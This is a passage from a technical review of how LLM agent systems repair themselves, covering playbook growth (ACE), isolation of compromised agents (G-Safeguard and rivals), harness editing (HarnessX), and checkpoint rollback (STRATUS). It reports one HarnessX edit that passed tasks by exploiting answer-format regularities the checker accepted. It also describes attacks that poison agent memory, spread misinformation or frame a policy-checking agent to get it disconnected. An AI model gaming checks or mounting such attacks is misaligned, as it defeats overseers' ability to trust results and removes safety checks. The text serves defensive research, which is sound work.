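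This calculation treats each rule separately. Tayebati and colleagues propose two other explanations, both of which concern the rules as a set.

The first problem is diluted context. The agent has more to read, so it gives less attention to the rule that matters now. For instance, the shop's agent may overlook the wrong-item exception because it has just read thirty rules about currencies and packaging, even if all thirty are correct.

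The second is conflict between rules. "Answer every complaint the same day" and "Wait for the warehouse to confirm before answering" are both sensible, but an agent can't follow both when the warehouse takes two days to confirm. Each rule would still pass a test on its own. Conflicts can also grow faster than the number of rules, because each new rule can conflict with every existing one. Thirteen rules form 78 pairs, and 70 rules form 2,415. If one pair in a thousand conflicted, the chance of at least one conflict would rise from about 8% to 91%.

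The two explanations call for different repairs. If the problem is dilution, the system should show the agent fewer rules at a time, and it matters little which irrelevant ones it leaves out. If the problem is conflict, the system has to find the two conflicting rules and reword or delete one of them. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by replacing half of the rules with irrelevant text of the same length. If the agent still does badly, the problem is probably length, and if it recovers, the problem was probably the content of the deleted rules. The Luna run did not include this comparison.

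To guard against accumulated harm, the software replays all its saved sessions with every active rule in force and raises an alarm if any session has lost 0.05 or more on any metric. Tayebati and colleagues give several reasons why this check could not detect Luna's decline. The saved sessions are all failures, while the decline appeared across the whole stream of tasks. A small average loss spread over many tasks may not lower any single session's score by 0.05. And if the agent does worse because it opens too many rule files in live use, a replay may not reproduce that.

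### ACE and context collapse

One way to keep a set of rules small is to have a language model shorten it periodically. However, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that the system must then choose what to keep before it is clear what later tasks will need.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method in which a model rewrites all of the agent's notes at every step. At step 60 of an AppWorld run, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

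Their own method, ACE, which Yusen Hu later studied, never asks a model to rewrite the whole playbook. It divides the work between three roles, which the same model can fill:

1. The Generator attempts a task using the playbook, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few short entries.

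Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has been marked "helpful" and "harmful". A new lesson therefore changes a few entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The code also compares entries by meaning to find near-duplicates, and it can prune the playbook when it gets too long.

On AppWorld's standard test set, most of the benefit depended on this update method. Each score below is the average of the share of individual tasks and the share of whole scenarios that the agent completed.

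| Agent on AppWorld | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 53.3% |
| ACE, rewriting the whole playbook | 56.9% |
| ACE, updating item by item | 70.3% |

Item-by-item updates prevent the sudden loss of good rules, but ACE can still add bad ones because it has no equivalent of the replay test. An entry goes into the playbook before anyone knows whether it causes regressions. Skipping the test saves money, and Zhang and colleagues count that as an advantage over GEPA, which repeatedly tests its prompts on separate examples. But it also makes ACE depend on the quality of the feedback. On FiNER, which asks a model to label items in financial reports, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE learned during the test and saw the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't see them.

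Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE's robustness by telling the Reflector to inject harmful lessons. With one harmful round in every five, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for normal ACE. Accuracy fell below the plain model's, to 66.7%, only when every round was harmful. ACE may be less robust in practice than these results suggest, because the normal rounds had access to correct answers and so could outweigh the harmful ones, and because real mistakes may be harder to spot than sabotage.

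### What goes wrong in a long playbook

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports results for ACE on FiNER when the Curator could only add entries. Over 1,000 training steps, the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate examples peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%.

By the end, the agent had largely stopped following the instruction about what to submit, and most of its failures had little to do with finance. In 72% of the samples it gave no answer that the checker could extract, up from 18% at the peak, and in many others it gave the wrong number of labels. Dilution would explain this well, because the instruction stayed the same while the text around it grew, but some entries may also have contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on FiNER barely changed when they capped the playbook at lengths between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, so pruning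 may be enough to avoid the collapse.

In other cases, the main problem was what the rules said rather than their length. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) uses randomized experiments to identify which blocks of a self-written playbook do harm. In each of the four harmful settings it examined, the damage came from one family of plausible-sounding rules. On AppWorld, those rules told the agent to submit an answer when it finished a task, even when the task didn't ask for one, and the checker then failed the run. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they made the agent check a product again or give up on it, and the agent bought less often with one such block in place.

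These rules were bad advice on their own, which suggests a simpler cause than dilution or conflict. The AppWorld rules came from poor feedback. When the Reflector was told only whether the agent had passed or failed, it guessed at what the checker required and wrote rules for an imaginary checker. It wrote no such rules when it could see which tests had failed.

The same experiments suggest that ACE-style counters may not reliably identify bad entries. Two of the models tagged harmful rules mostly as "helpful", so a program that deleted the worst-tagged entries would have kept those rules. With another, smaller model, most of the tags on harmful rules were correct. A tag records the model's opinion of a rule after one attempt, and a model that finds a rule convincing enough to write may also find it convincing when it reviews the result. Leaving the rule out of randomly chosen runs and comparing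 the scores avoids this problem but takes many more runs.

Even a short playbook can get worse as an agent adds rules. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) describes an agent that learns to reconstruct laboratory procedures. The agent's performance declined when its playbook grew from 18 learned rules to 23, and two of the new rules may have contributed. The comparison covers only five procedures, with one selected run of each, and the agent's collection of worked examples grew at the same time.

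### When a playbook helps

In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu also asked whether ACE's optimiser, the part that writes the lessons, could get better with practice. In ordinary ACE, the playbook carries over from task to task, but the optimiser that updates it has no memory. Hu tried two variants that gave the optimiser a memory. The second started with experience from practice runs in which the agent could retry tasks.

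Neither variant reliably beat the corresponding version of ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the variant with memory produced a much larger playbook and performed worse, which Hu presents as evidence that an overgrown playbook can do harm. This fits the other evidence on long playbooks, but the optimiser's memory and the playbook's size changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

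These null results come from comparing one form of ACE with another, so they don't contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported for ACE over an agent without a playbook. ACE's failure to help consistently on Toolathlon challenges those gains more directly, though the faulty tasks that Hu's audit found there could have hidden a real gain.

The difference between the benchmarks probably matters. AppWorld's tasks are related and repeatedly use the same apps, so a lesson about one app's search function is useful many times. Toolathlon's tasks are more varied, so an agent that attempts each task only once has fewer chances to reuse what it has written.

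A narrow workplace task is closer to AppWorld in this respect. In *Self-Improving LLM Contexts for Agentic AI*, Frisk and Hansson (2026) applied an extended version of ACE to an agent at the company Recorded Future that searches for information about cyber threats. The Reflector could read the documentation and, in some versions, investigate before drawing a lesson. The best version raised first-attempt success by 15.1 percentage points without access to correct answers. Part of the improvement may come from the documentation, which a person could have added to the prompt directly.

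An agent also needs a way to remove rules from its playbook. In *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), agents that accumulated rules without evaluating them were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than agents with no rules. The full system records the predictions made with each rule and retires a rule that the agent cites often and that keeps producing wrong predictions. Editing a rule in place undermines this, because the recorded predictions were made with the old wording. If the shop's agent changes "Never refund delivery charges" to "Refund delivery only for wrong items", the new rule should start with an empty record, and the old rule's record of failures should be kept so that the agent doesn't write it again.

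## Isolating a module: when cutting off a component helps or harms

Retiring a bad rule removes a sentence or two from an agent's context. A repair program can also disable a larger component, such as a tool, a stored note or one of several agents. This helps only if the program picks the right component and the system can work without it.

### Ways to cut off a part

To remove a tool, the harness must delete the tool's description from the list the model reads and reject any calls the model still makes to it, for example because the tool appears earlier in the conversation.

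A fallback is a substitute for the missing part. If the shop's currency tool fails, the support agent could switch to a second currency service, to yesterday's saved rates or to a human colleague.

The harness quarantines a memory entry by marking it so that searches skip it, but keeps the entry for inspection. This loses less than restoring the whole memory from a checkpoint. But the agent may already have copied the false note about delivery charges into a summary or the shop's help page, and quarantining the original leaves those copies in use.

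In a multi-agent system, the program can block one agent's messages to the others. The blocked agent can still read messages and use its tools, so a refund agent may keep paying refunds unless the program also takes away its payment tool.

A circuit breaker automates both the decision to disconnect a part and the decision to reconnect it. Software engineers borrowed the name from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit lets the current flow. The breaker has three states:

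- Closed: calls go through as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, say five in a minute, the breaker rejects every call immediately or sends it to a fallback.
- Half-open: after a pause, the breaker lets a few test calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if one fails it opens again.

A circuit breaker that cuts off a component after repeated errors works well when a service is down, because the agent stops wasting time on retries and the service has a chance to recover. But it will never cut off a tool that returns last month's exchange rates, since every call to that tool succeeds. The breaker would have to count something other than errors, such as rates that differ from a second source by more than 1%. A few successful test calls are weak evidence that an unreliable component has recovered, just as a few successful reruns are weak evidence that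 a repair worked.

### G-Safeguard: disconnecting a compromised agent

In *G-Safeguard*, Shilong Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested automatic disconnection in groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They turned some agents into attackers by instructing them to spread misinformation, planting false information in their memory, or feeding them harmful instructions through a tool. The agents could talk only along fixed links, which formed a chain, a tree, a star or a random network.

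After each round, G-Safeguard does the following:

1. It converts each agent's statements, and the messages between each pair of agents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It arranges these in a graph, with agents as points and messages as links.
3. A graph neural network, which combines the numbers for each agent with those of its neighbours, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
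4. It removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent from the next round.

The graph gives the detector information it couldn't get from one agent's output. An agent that starts a false claim and an agent that repeats it may write the same sentence, but only the second has just received it from a neighbour.

Shilong Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labeled. A company running agents would rarely have such labels. *BlindGuard* (2025), a later detector, learns without them and treats G-Safeguard's results as an upper bound because G-Safeguard trains with them.

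The results below come from the random networks. They give the share of agents whose output was wrong or harmful.

| Model and attack | At the start | After three rounds, no isolation | After three rounds, with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, misinformation | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, misinformation | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, false memories | 10.7% | 44.7% | 17.0% |
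| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 3.3% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attack | 5.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

In most cases isolation stopped nearly all of the spread. It also worked in larger groups than those used for training. Among 65 agents, 51% misbehaved after three rounds without isolation and 12% with it.

The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku under tool attack, where the share of agents that misbehaved was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with isolation than without it in all four kinds of network. This may be because the detector, which was trained on another model's conversations, cut off healthy agents that were steering the others away from the attack, but the results don't show whether this happened.

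A group can outvote a few misbehaving agents, so their share doesn't directly measure the group's success. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran G-Safeguard themselves and measured how often the majority gave the right answer after three rounds. They were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate G-Safeguard's performance.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, G-Safeguard |
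|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 41.7% | 68.3% | 16.7% | 78.3% |
| General knowledge | 60.0% | 81.7% | 38.3% | 78.3% |
| Maths problems | 81.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Questions with false memories | 63.3% | 83.3% | 53.3% | 88.3% |

Isolation helped in every row, and most where the attack had done the most damage.

#### Agents that already believe the error

The program disconnects an attacker only after at least one round of discussion. By then the attacker may have convinced some of its neighbours, and they keep spreading the error after it is disconnected. Zhou and colleagues call these neighbours "infected". In their experiment, misbehaviour after three rounds was 11% higher under memory attacks and 30% higher under tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

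INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of a healthy agent and uses a language model to remove the harmful content from infected agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, these repairs raised success on the questions with false memories to 96.7%, from 83.3% with G-Safeguard, but the two methods tied on maths.

The replacement copies everything from the healthy agent, including its role, memory and tools. That does no harm when all the agents answer the same question and then vote. In the shop, copying the refund agent to replace a compromised policy agent would leave two refund agents and no agent to check the policy.

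### How sure the program has to be

Suppose a system with a faulty part completes 50% of its tasks. It completes 65% if the program removes the faulty part, and 30% if the program removes a healthy part and leaves the fault in place. If the program blames the right part with probability p, the expected success rate after isolation is

65p + 30(1 − p)

This exceeds 50 only if 35p > 20, so p must be more than 20/35, or about 57%. A wrong removal loses 20 points and a right one gains only 15, so the program has to be right more often than not.

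In general, let F be the success rate with the fault left alone, R the rate after removing the right part, and W the rate after removing a wrong one. Isolation helps on average when

p > (F − W) / (R − W)

as long as R is greater than F. If the system does no better without the faulty part than with it, isolation never pays, however good the diagnosis.

| Situation | F | R | W | Required accuracy |
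|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 65% | 30% | 57% |
| A fallback replaces whatever the program removes | 50% | 65% | 45% | 25% |
| The system can barely spare the faulty part | 50% | 52% | 30% | 91% |
| The system needs the faulty part | 50% | 45% | 30% | Isolation never helps |

A decent fallback makes a big difference because it limits the harm from isolating the wrong module. In the second row, the program can misidentify the faulty module nearly three times out of four before isolation does more harm than good.

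The best method in the original Who&When study was 53.5% accurate. At that accuracy, isolation in the first example would lower the success rate from 50% to 48.7%. This comparison is only illustrative, because the study used different systems and the three success rates here are invented.

The formula also applies only when a component is faulty. If the alarm goes off in a healthy system, removing any component makes the system worse.

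### False alarms and specialised agents

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured G-Safeguard's false alarms during attacks whose wording closely imitated harmless messages. They tested synchronous systems, where all agents speak in shared rounds, and asynchronous systems, where each agent works whenever its input is ready. Asynchronous systems are increasingly common in practice.

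| G-Safeguard, range over five attack tests | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents it flagged | 78–82% | 49–55% |
| Healthy agents it flagged | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| Flagged agents that really were compromised | 66–72% | 37–42% |

The last row gives p in the break-even formula. With the invented success rates above, G-Safeguard would exceed the 57% threshold in synchronous systems but fall below it in asynchronous ones, where it flagged healthy agents almost as often as compromised ones. Its designers did not have asynchronous systems in mind, since the method analyses complete rounds. The results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points, so an average of 70% can include runs in which most of its flags were wrong.

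Even the better figures depend on how many agents are compromised. They correspond to a group in which nearly four in ten agents are compromised, and a real system would usually have far fewer. Suppose one agent in a group of ten is compromised, and the detector flags 82% of compromised agents and 20% of healthy ones. Each round, it will flag an average of 0.82 compromised agents and 1.8 healthy ones, so only 31% of its flags will be correct. In a group of eight healthy agents, it will flag at least one in 83% of rounds if its errors are independent.

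A program could wait until the detector has flagged the same agent twice in a row before isolating it. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, this rule would flag 67% of compromised agents and only 4% of healthy ones, and about 65% of the flagged agents would be compromised. But waiting gives the attacker another round to communicate with the other agents. The errors also probably aren't independent, since an agent with an unusual role or writing style may look suspicious every time.

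Besides false alarms, another problem is that a defended system may not produce an answer. Xu and colleagues also tested a system that answers questions from several documents, in which five specialist agents respectively identify names, find documents, select evidence, reason about it and write the answer. G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate from 88% to 15%, but the system produced a final answer in only 68% of runs. Xu and colleagues describe this as a fall from 96%, but that is the rate with their own method, and they give no completion rate for the system under attack without a defence. Their measure also counts wrong answers, so the share of correct answers was presumably even lower.

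The AcMAS method leaves a suspect agent connected. It monitors each agent's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, and looks for those far from the average for normal work. It then shifts them back towards the average and has the model write the reply again. This requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with models available only through an online service.

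Xu and colleagues compared the two repairs by keeping the AcMAS detector but isolating the flagged agents instead of correcting them. About 96% of the detector's flags were correct, yet the system completed 68% of runs, compared with 98% when AcMAS corrected the agents. This supports their argument that cutting off a specialist can stop the work even when that specialist is compromised. Strangely, isolation gave exactly the same completion rate and 15% attack success rate with G-Safeguard's detector, which was wrong far more often. If both results are accurate, false alarms had little effect on this task.

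*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on agents that recommend products. BlindGuard did worse than G-Safeguard. It only moderately reduced the spread among the agents that represent users, and its false-alarm rates were 30–35% in synchronous systems.

Removing suspected agents can also leave a group worse off than it would be with no defence. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents under attack solved 81.7% of maths problems with no defence, but only 65.0% with AgentXposed's "kick" mode. A milder mode that tries to guide suspects back also lowered the score, to 75.0%, so removal can't fully explain the drop.

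### Removing a part that others depend on

Some components exist to block other components' mistakes. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, lists defences that assign one agent to inspect the behaviour of the rest. A repair program can easily mistake such an agent for a faulty one. Suppose the shop's policy agent correctly rejects a third of proposed refunds. A circuit breaker that counts rejections as failures would cut off the agent and let refunds through without a policy check. No refunds would then be counted as failed, so the repair would look successful. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that the harness should count refusals separately from errors.

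### One cause behind several parts

If the shop's policy document is out of date, the agent that quotes it, the agent that calculates refunds and the agent that writes the help page will all make mistakes. Isolating them one at a time removes three functions without correcting the document. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with orchestration, the planning that divides a task among agents. If a plan leaves out a subtask or gives two agents conflicting ones, no single agent is at fault.

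Isolation also becomes less useful as a fault spreads, because fewer healthy parts remain. Xu and colleagues found that when three quarters of the agents were compromised, systems with isolation-based defences completed 52% of runs, compared with 82% for AcMAS. A program could detect this spread by counting the parts it has flagged. If several fail within a short time, it is probably better to look for something they share, such as a document, a model or a recent update, than to cut them all off.

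### A fallback that nobody notices

A fallback is harder to notice the more closely it imitates the original. When the shop's currency service fails, a breaker may switch to saved rates. The quotes still look normal and every call succeeds, but the rates get older each day, so the breaker has turned a visible fault into the stale-rate fault. The same can happen when a harness replaces an unavailable model with a cheaper one that writes just as fluently but reasons less well.

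No experiment described here measures how often this happens, but the remedy takes little work. The harness can label and date everything the fallback produces, much as VIGIL marked its diagnosis from stored scores as provisional. It can also set an expiry time, after which the agent stops quoting refunds in foreign currencies and passes them to a person.

### Provoking a false alarm

An attacker can also exploit an automatic cut-off. Suppose a customer submits a complaint containing text that reads like an attempt to take over the agent, and the policy agent quotes that text when explaining why it won't approve the refund. A detector that judges agents by what they write may flag the policy agent and disconnect it, removing the only agent that was blocking the refund. With an ordinary circuit breaker, an attacker might be able to shut a tool down for every customer by sending a stream of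 malformed requests.

This is also an argument rather than a finding, because the studies above tested attackers who try to mislead other agents, not attackers who try to frame them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in AcMAS, which can update its baseline for normal behaviour as it runs. They describe attacks that gradually shift the agents' activations as an open problem.

A separate circuit breaker for each customer would limit the damage from malformed requests. The harness can also fail safely when it disconnects a component that acts as a check. For example, if the policy agent is disconnected, refunds should wait for a person to review them instead of going through unchecked.

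### HarnessX: isolating a repair

So far, isolation has meant taking a component suspected of a fault out of use. A system can also isolate a repair by limiting the tasks it applies to. For example, the shop could keep separate versions of its agent's harness for ordinary and wrong-item returns, and put the rule "Never refund delivery charges" only in the version for ordinary returns.

In *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a language model reads the records of an agent's runs and proposes edits to its harness, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and control code. A fixed check then rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had solved before. In the basic version, all tasks share one harness, so the check rejects even an edit that fixes five tasks and breaks one.

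In the version with separate variants, such an edit creates a new copy of the harness instead. The system sends each task to the variant with the best record on similar tasks, and tests later edits to a variant only on that variant's tasks. When it reaches the maximum number of variants, it retires the worst one to make room.

The Darwin Agent Team compared the two versions over 15 rounds of edits on 103 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. GPT-5.4 did the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the edits.

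| | One shared harness | Separate variants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved before any edits | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Best result | 73.8% (round 4) | 87.4% (round 14) |
| Result at the end | 49.5% | 87.4% |
| Tokens used | 143.7 million | 107.8 million |

Separate variants finished nearly 38 points ahead of the shared harness, but that gap exaggerates their benefit because anyone using the shared harness could have gone back to an earlier version and kept 73.8%. It is fairer to compare the best result from each approach, and these differ by 13.6 points.

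#### How the shared harness got worse despite the check

The shared harness lost about 25 tasks although the check was supposed to protect every task it had solved. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and the check counts the task as solved if either succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is q, the task passes with probability

1 − (1 − q)²

At q = 0.9, the check passes 99% of the time. If an edit lowers q to 0.6, the check still passes 84% of the time, so it will usually miss a serious loss. The next edit can lower q again. The Darwin Agent Team's own explanation is that the individual losses were too small to detect and added up.

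Separate variants limit how far each loss can spread, but they all rely on the same two-attempt check. More attempts per task would make the check more sensitive but use more compute.

#### What the result leaves open

The variants seem to matter more than how the system writes its edits. When the Darwin Agent Team replaced their four-stage editing process with a single agent and kept the variants, the system reached 86.4%, within sampling error of the original 87.4%.

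All of these scores come from the tasks used to develop the edits, not from new ones. This matters especially for the variants, because HarnessX chooses a variant for each task partly by how well that variant did on those same tasks. For a new task, it uses the variant with the best overall record, even if a specialised variant would suit the task better. The agent may therefore do less well on new tasks than 87.4% suggests.

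Isolating repairs adds maintenance even when tasks are routed correctly. If the shop changes its refund policy, someone has to correct every variant that mentions it. And if a return is sent to the wrong variant, it gets the wrong rule, even though each variant is correct for its intended tasks.

#### Three failures along the way

The Darwin Agent Team also analyse three runs in which the shared harness caused problems. In a GAIA run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an edit in round 10 added a tool that raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%. The tool fixed document retrieval for most of the newly solved tasks, but some passed only because it exploited regularities in the answer format that the checker accepted. The system detected this in the run records and, two rounds later, restricted the tool to tasks where it could confirm the result by a second method.

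In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the system kept making small changes to the prompt that gained less than one point per round. Before each edit, it had to predict which failing tasks the edit would fix. Its predictions were 80% right in round 3 and all wrong by round 7, a sign that rewording the prompt had stopped helping.

The worst of the three failures occurred in a telecom customer-service test, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system added a reminder rule in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The reviewing stage flagged that all five edits were of the same kind but approved a sixth, and compliance fell to 80.7%. Separate variants might not have prevented this, because reminders that conflict on the same task would do so in any variant that contained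 them all. The system recovered by round 9, after it replaced all the reminders with a structural change to the harness.

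## Rolling back actions: what a checkpoint restores and what it cannot

Anyone running HarnessX's shared harness could have recovered its earlier behaviour by restoring an earlier copy. An agent that has been dealing with customers is harder to roll back. If the shop's support agent has paid a refund and emailed the customer, restoring its memory to this morning's copy deletes its record of both actions but doesn't return the money or withdraw the email.

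### Restoring a copy and compensating for an action

Restoring a saved copy replaces the current state with an earlier one. This works for anything the system can save and overwrite, such as a conversation, a memory store, a folder of files or a database. A compensating action is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund after a payment.

Compensation doesn't restore the exact earlier state. Both the payment and the refund stay on the account, the bank may keep a fee, and the customer may have been overdrawn in between. Some actions can be only weakly compensated. A second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have read the first one.

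Compensation also needs a record of what to reverse, and restoring a checkpoint can delete that record. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new access credential from a cloud service and crashes before saving the credential's identifier. After the restore, the agent requests and gets a second credential, while the first stays active and untracked. The record of outside actions is therefore safer somewhere the restore doesn't touch.

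### What current tools save

Wu and colleagues compared checkpoints in five systems. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent, and E2B supplies isolated virtual computers for agents to work in. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's and Google's documentation.

| System | What it can restore | What it leaves as it is |
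|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier turns, and any file over 10 MB |
| Cline | Project files, the task history, or both | Running programs and files outside the project |
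| E2B | The virtual computer's files and memory, including running programs | Anything stored outside that computer |
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools | Files that it changed with shell commands |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | State and files belonging to one session | State shared across the app or the user's sessions, and outside systems |

If Claude Code renames a function in one file with its editing tool and in 20 others with a shell command, rewinding restores the old name only in the first file, and the program no longer works. This happens because checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands. *File checkpointing*, Anthropic's developer guide to the feature, says they don't track edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) either.

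Google warns that ADK's rewind doesn't update the session's state, files and event history in one indivisible operation, and advises developers not to rewind an active session. Google also leaves it to developers to restore outside systems.

Restoring only part of a checkpoint can leave an agent with false information. For example, an agent repairs a file, tests it and notes in the conversation that the tests passed. If the system then restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the broken file as tested.

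Wu and colleagues measured how often such problems arise by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and looking for five kinds of mismatch.

| Problem after the restore | Share of 1,735 runs | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the steps gave a different result | 67.7% | All five |
| The checkpoint lacked state that the agent needed | 67.2% | All except E2B |
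| Restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% | Hermes and Cline |
| The outside world had changed | 11.4% | LangGraph, Hermes and E2B |
| The agent had lost the record of a lasting outside action | 2.3% | All five |

Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if the affected state could change the outcome, whether or not the task failed, and a language model decided which states those were. The rate would probably be higher than 2.3% for a shop's refund agent, because few of the benchmark tasks involved payments, messages or other lasting actions on outside services.

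### STRATUS: undoing failed repairs to a cloud service

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can undo much of what it does. The system repairs online services made up of many small programs running on many machines. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third makes repairs and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. Ordinary code decides which agent runs next.

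The services run on Kubernetes, a widely used program that stores a description of what should be running and adjusts the system to match it. This makes changes much easier to undo, because STRATUS mostly has to restore the old description.

The undo mechanism works as follows:

1. When the repair agent changes a resource, the software records the command and the resource's earlier state on top of a stack.
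2. If the repair fails, the undo agent takes the top record off the stack and restores that state.
3. It continues down the stack until it has reversed every change.

The order of undoing matters when several changes affect the same resource. If the agent has edited a service's settings twice, the undo agent first restores the settings from before the second edit, then those from before the first.

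STRATUS either rejects commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a whole group of services, or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

#### The no-regression condition

STRATUS groups up to 20 commands into a "transaction", which it either keeps or undoes as a whole. To decide, it compares the severity of the failure before and after. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

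μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS keeps the transaction if the system is still up and

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

In one STRATUS example, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a bad software version, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the transaction.

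Chen and colleagues then argue that, between transactions, severity never exceeds its starting value b. Reading logs changes nothing, a transaction that STRATUS keeps leaves severity no higher than it was, and undoing a transaction restores the previous state. So if severity is at most b before a step, it is also at most b afterward.

They make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
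- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- A transaction has a limited number of commands.

The third assumption limits how long a bad attempt can last, but the proof relies only on the other two. The exact-undo assumption is the least likely to hold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own data or interacts with outside systems.

The proof also assumes that the service doesn't change while the agents only read from it, but a failing service can get worse on its own, for example as a disk fills up. The proof therefore supports only the narrower claim that STRATUS's own actions don't leave the service worse. Users may still notice a failed attempt, because the bad software version was running until STRATUS removed it.

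Because STRATUS uses a single severity score, it can also keep a change that fixes several minor problems but causes a more serious one. Suppose an alert counts 1, a broken guarantee 2 and an unhealthy machine 5. A transaction that starts with five alerts and two broken guarantees has a severity of 9. If it clears all the alerts and repairs one guarantee but makes a healthy machine unhealthy, severity falls to 7 and STRATUS keeps the change. Lost customer records don't count toward severity unless they trigger an alert or break a guarantee.

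#### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into live test services. All the agents below used GPT-4o.

| Problems solved | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

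On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems and the best other agent solved six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a single attempt STRATUS solved only two, so its lead came from retrying, which it could do up to nine times. It averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the other agent.

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems when it could undo a failed repair before retrying. It solved only three when it retried from whatever state the last attempt had left behind, apparently because failed repairs had made the service harder to fix.

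On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed programs removed the fault because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the restarted copies. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. They also found that on ITBench the agent could easily notice many of its mistakes, such as naming a software version that doesn't exist, and correct them on the next attempt.

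STRATUS needs good checks to determine when to retry. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service had started with the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. A check of component health alone would have passed. After STRATUS corrected the file, all 120 test requests succeeded.

These are still test services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, likewise finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

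### Transient and deterministic faults

Restarting a program and trying again works on a transient fault, such as a brief network failure, but not on a deterministic fault, which produces the same failure every time under the same conditions.

If each attempt fails independently 40% of the time, three attempts all fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.936. But if the shop's refund service rejects a request because a required field is missing, every identical retry will also fail.

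Repeated failure is therefore useful evidence. If a program starts out thinking that the two kinds of fault are equally likely, and a transient fault would make each attempt fail 40% of the time, the probability that the fault is deterministic changes as follows:

| Failed attempts in a row | Probability that the fault is deterministic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 94% |

After three failures, the program should usually stop repeating itself and change something. STRATUS does this by trying a different repair after each undo.

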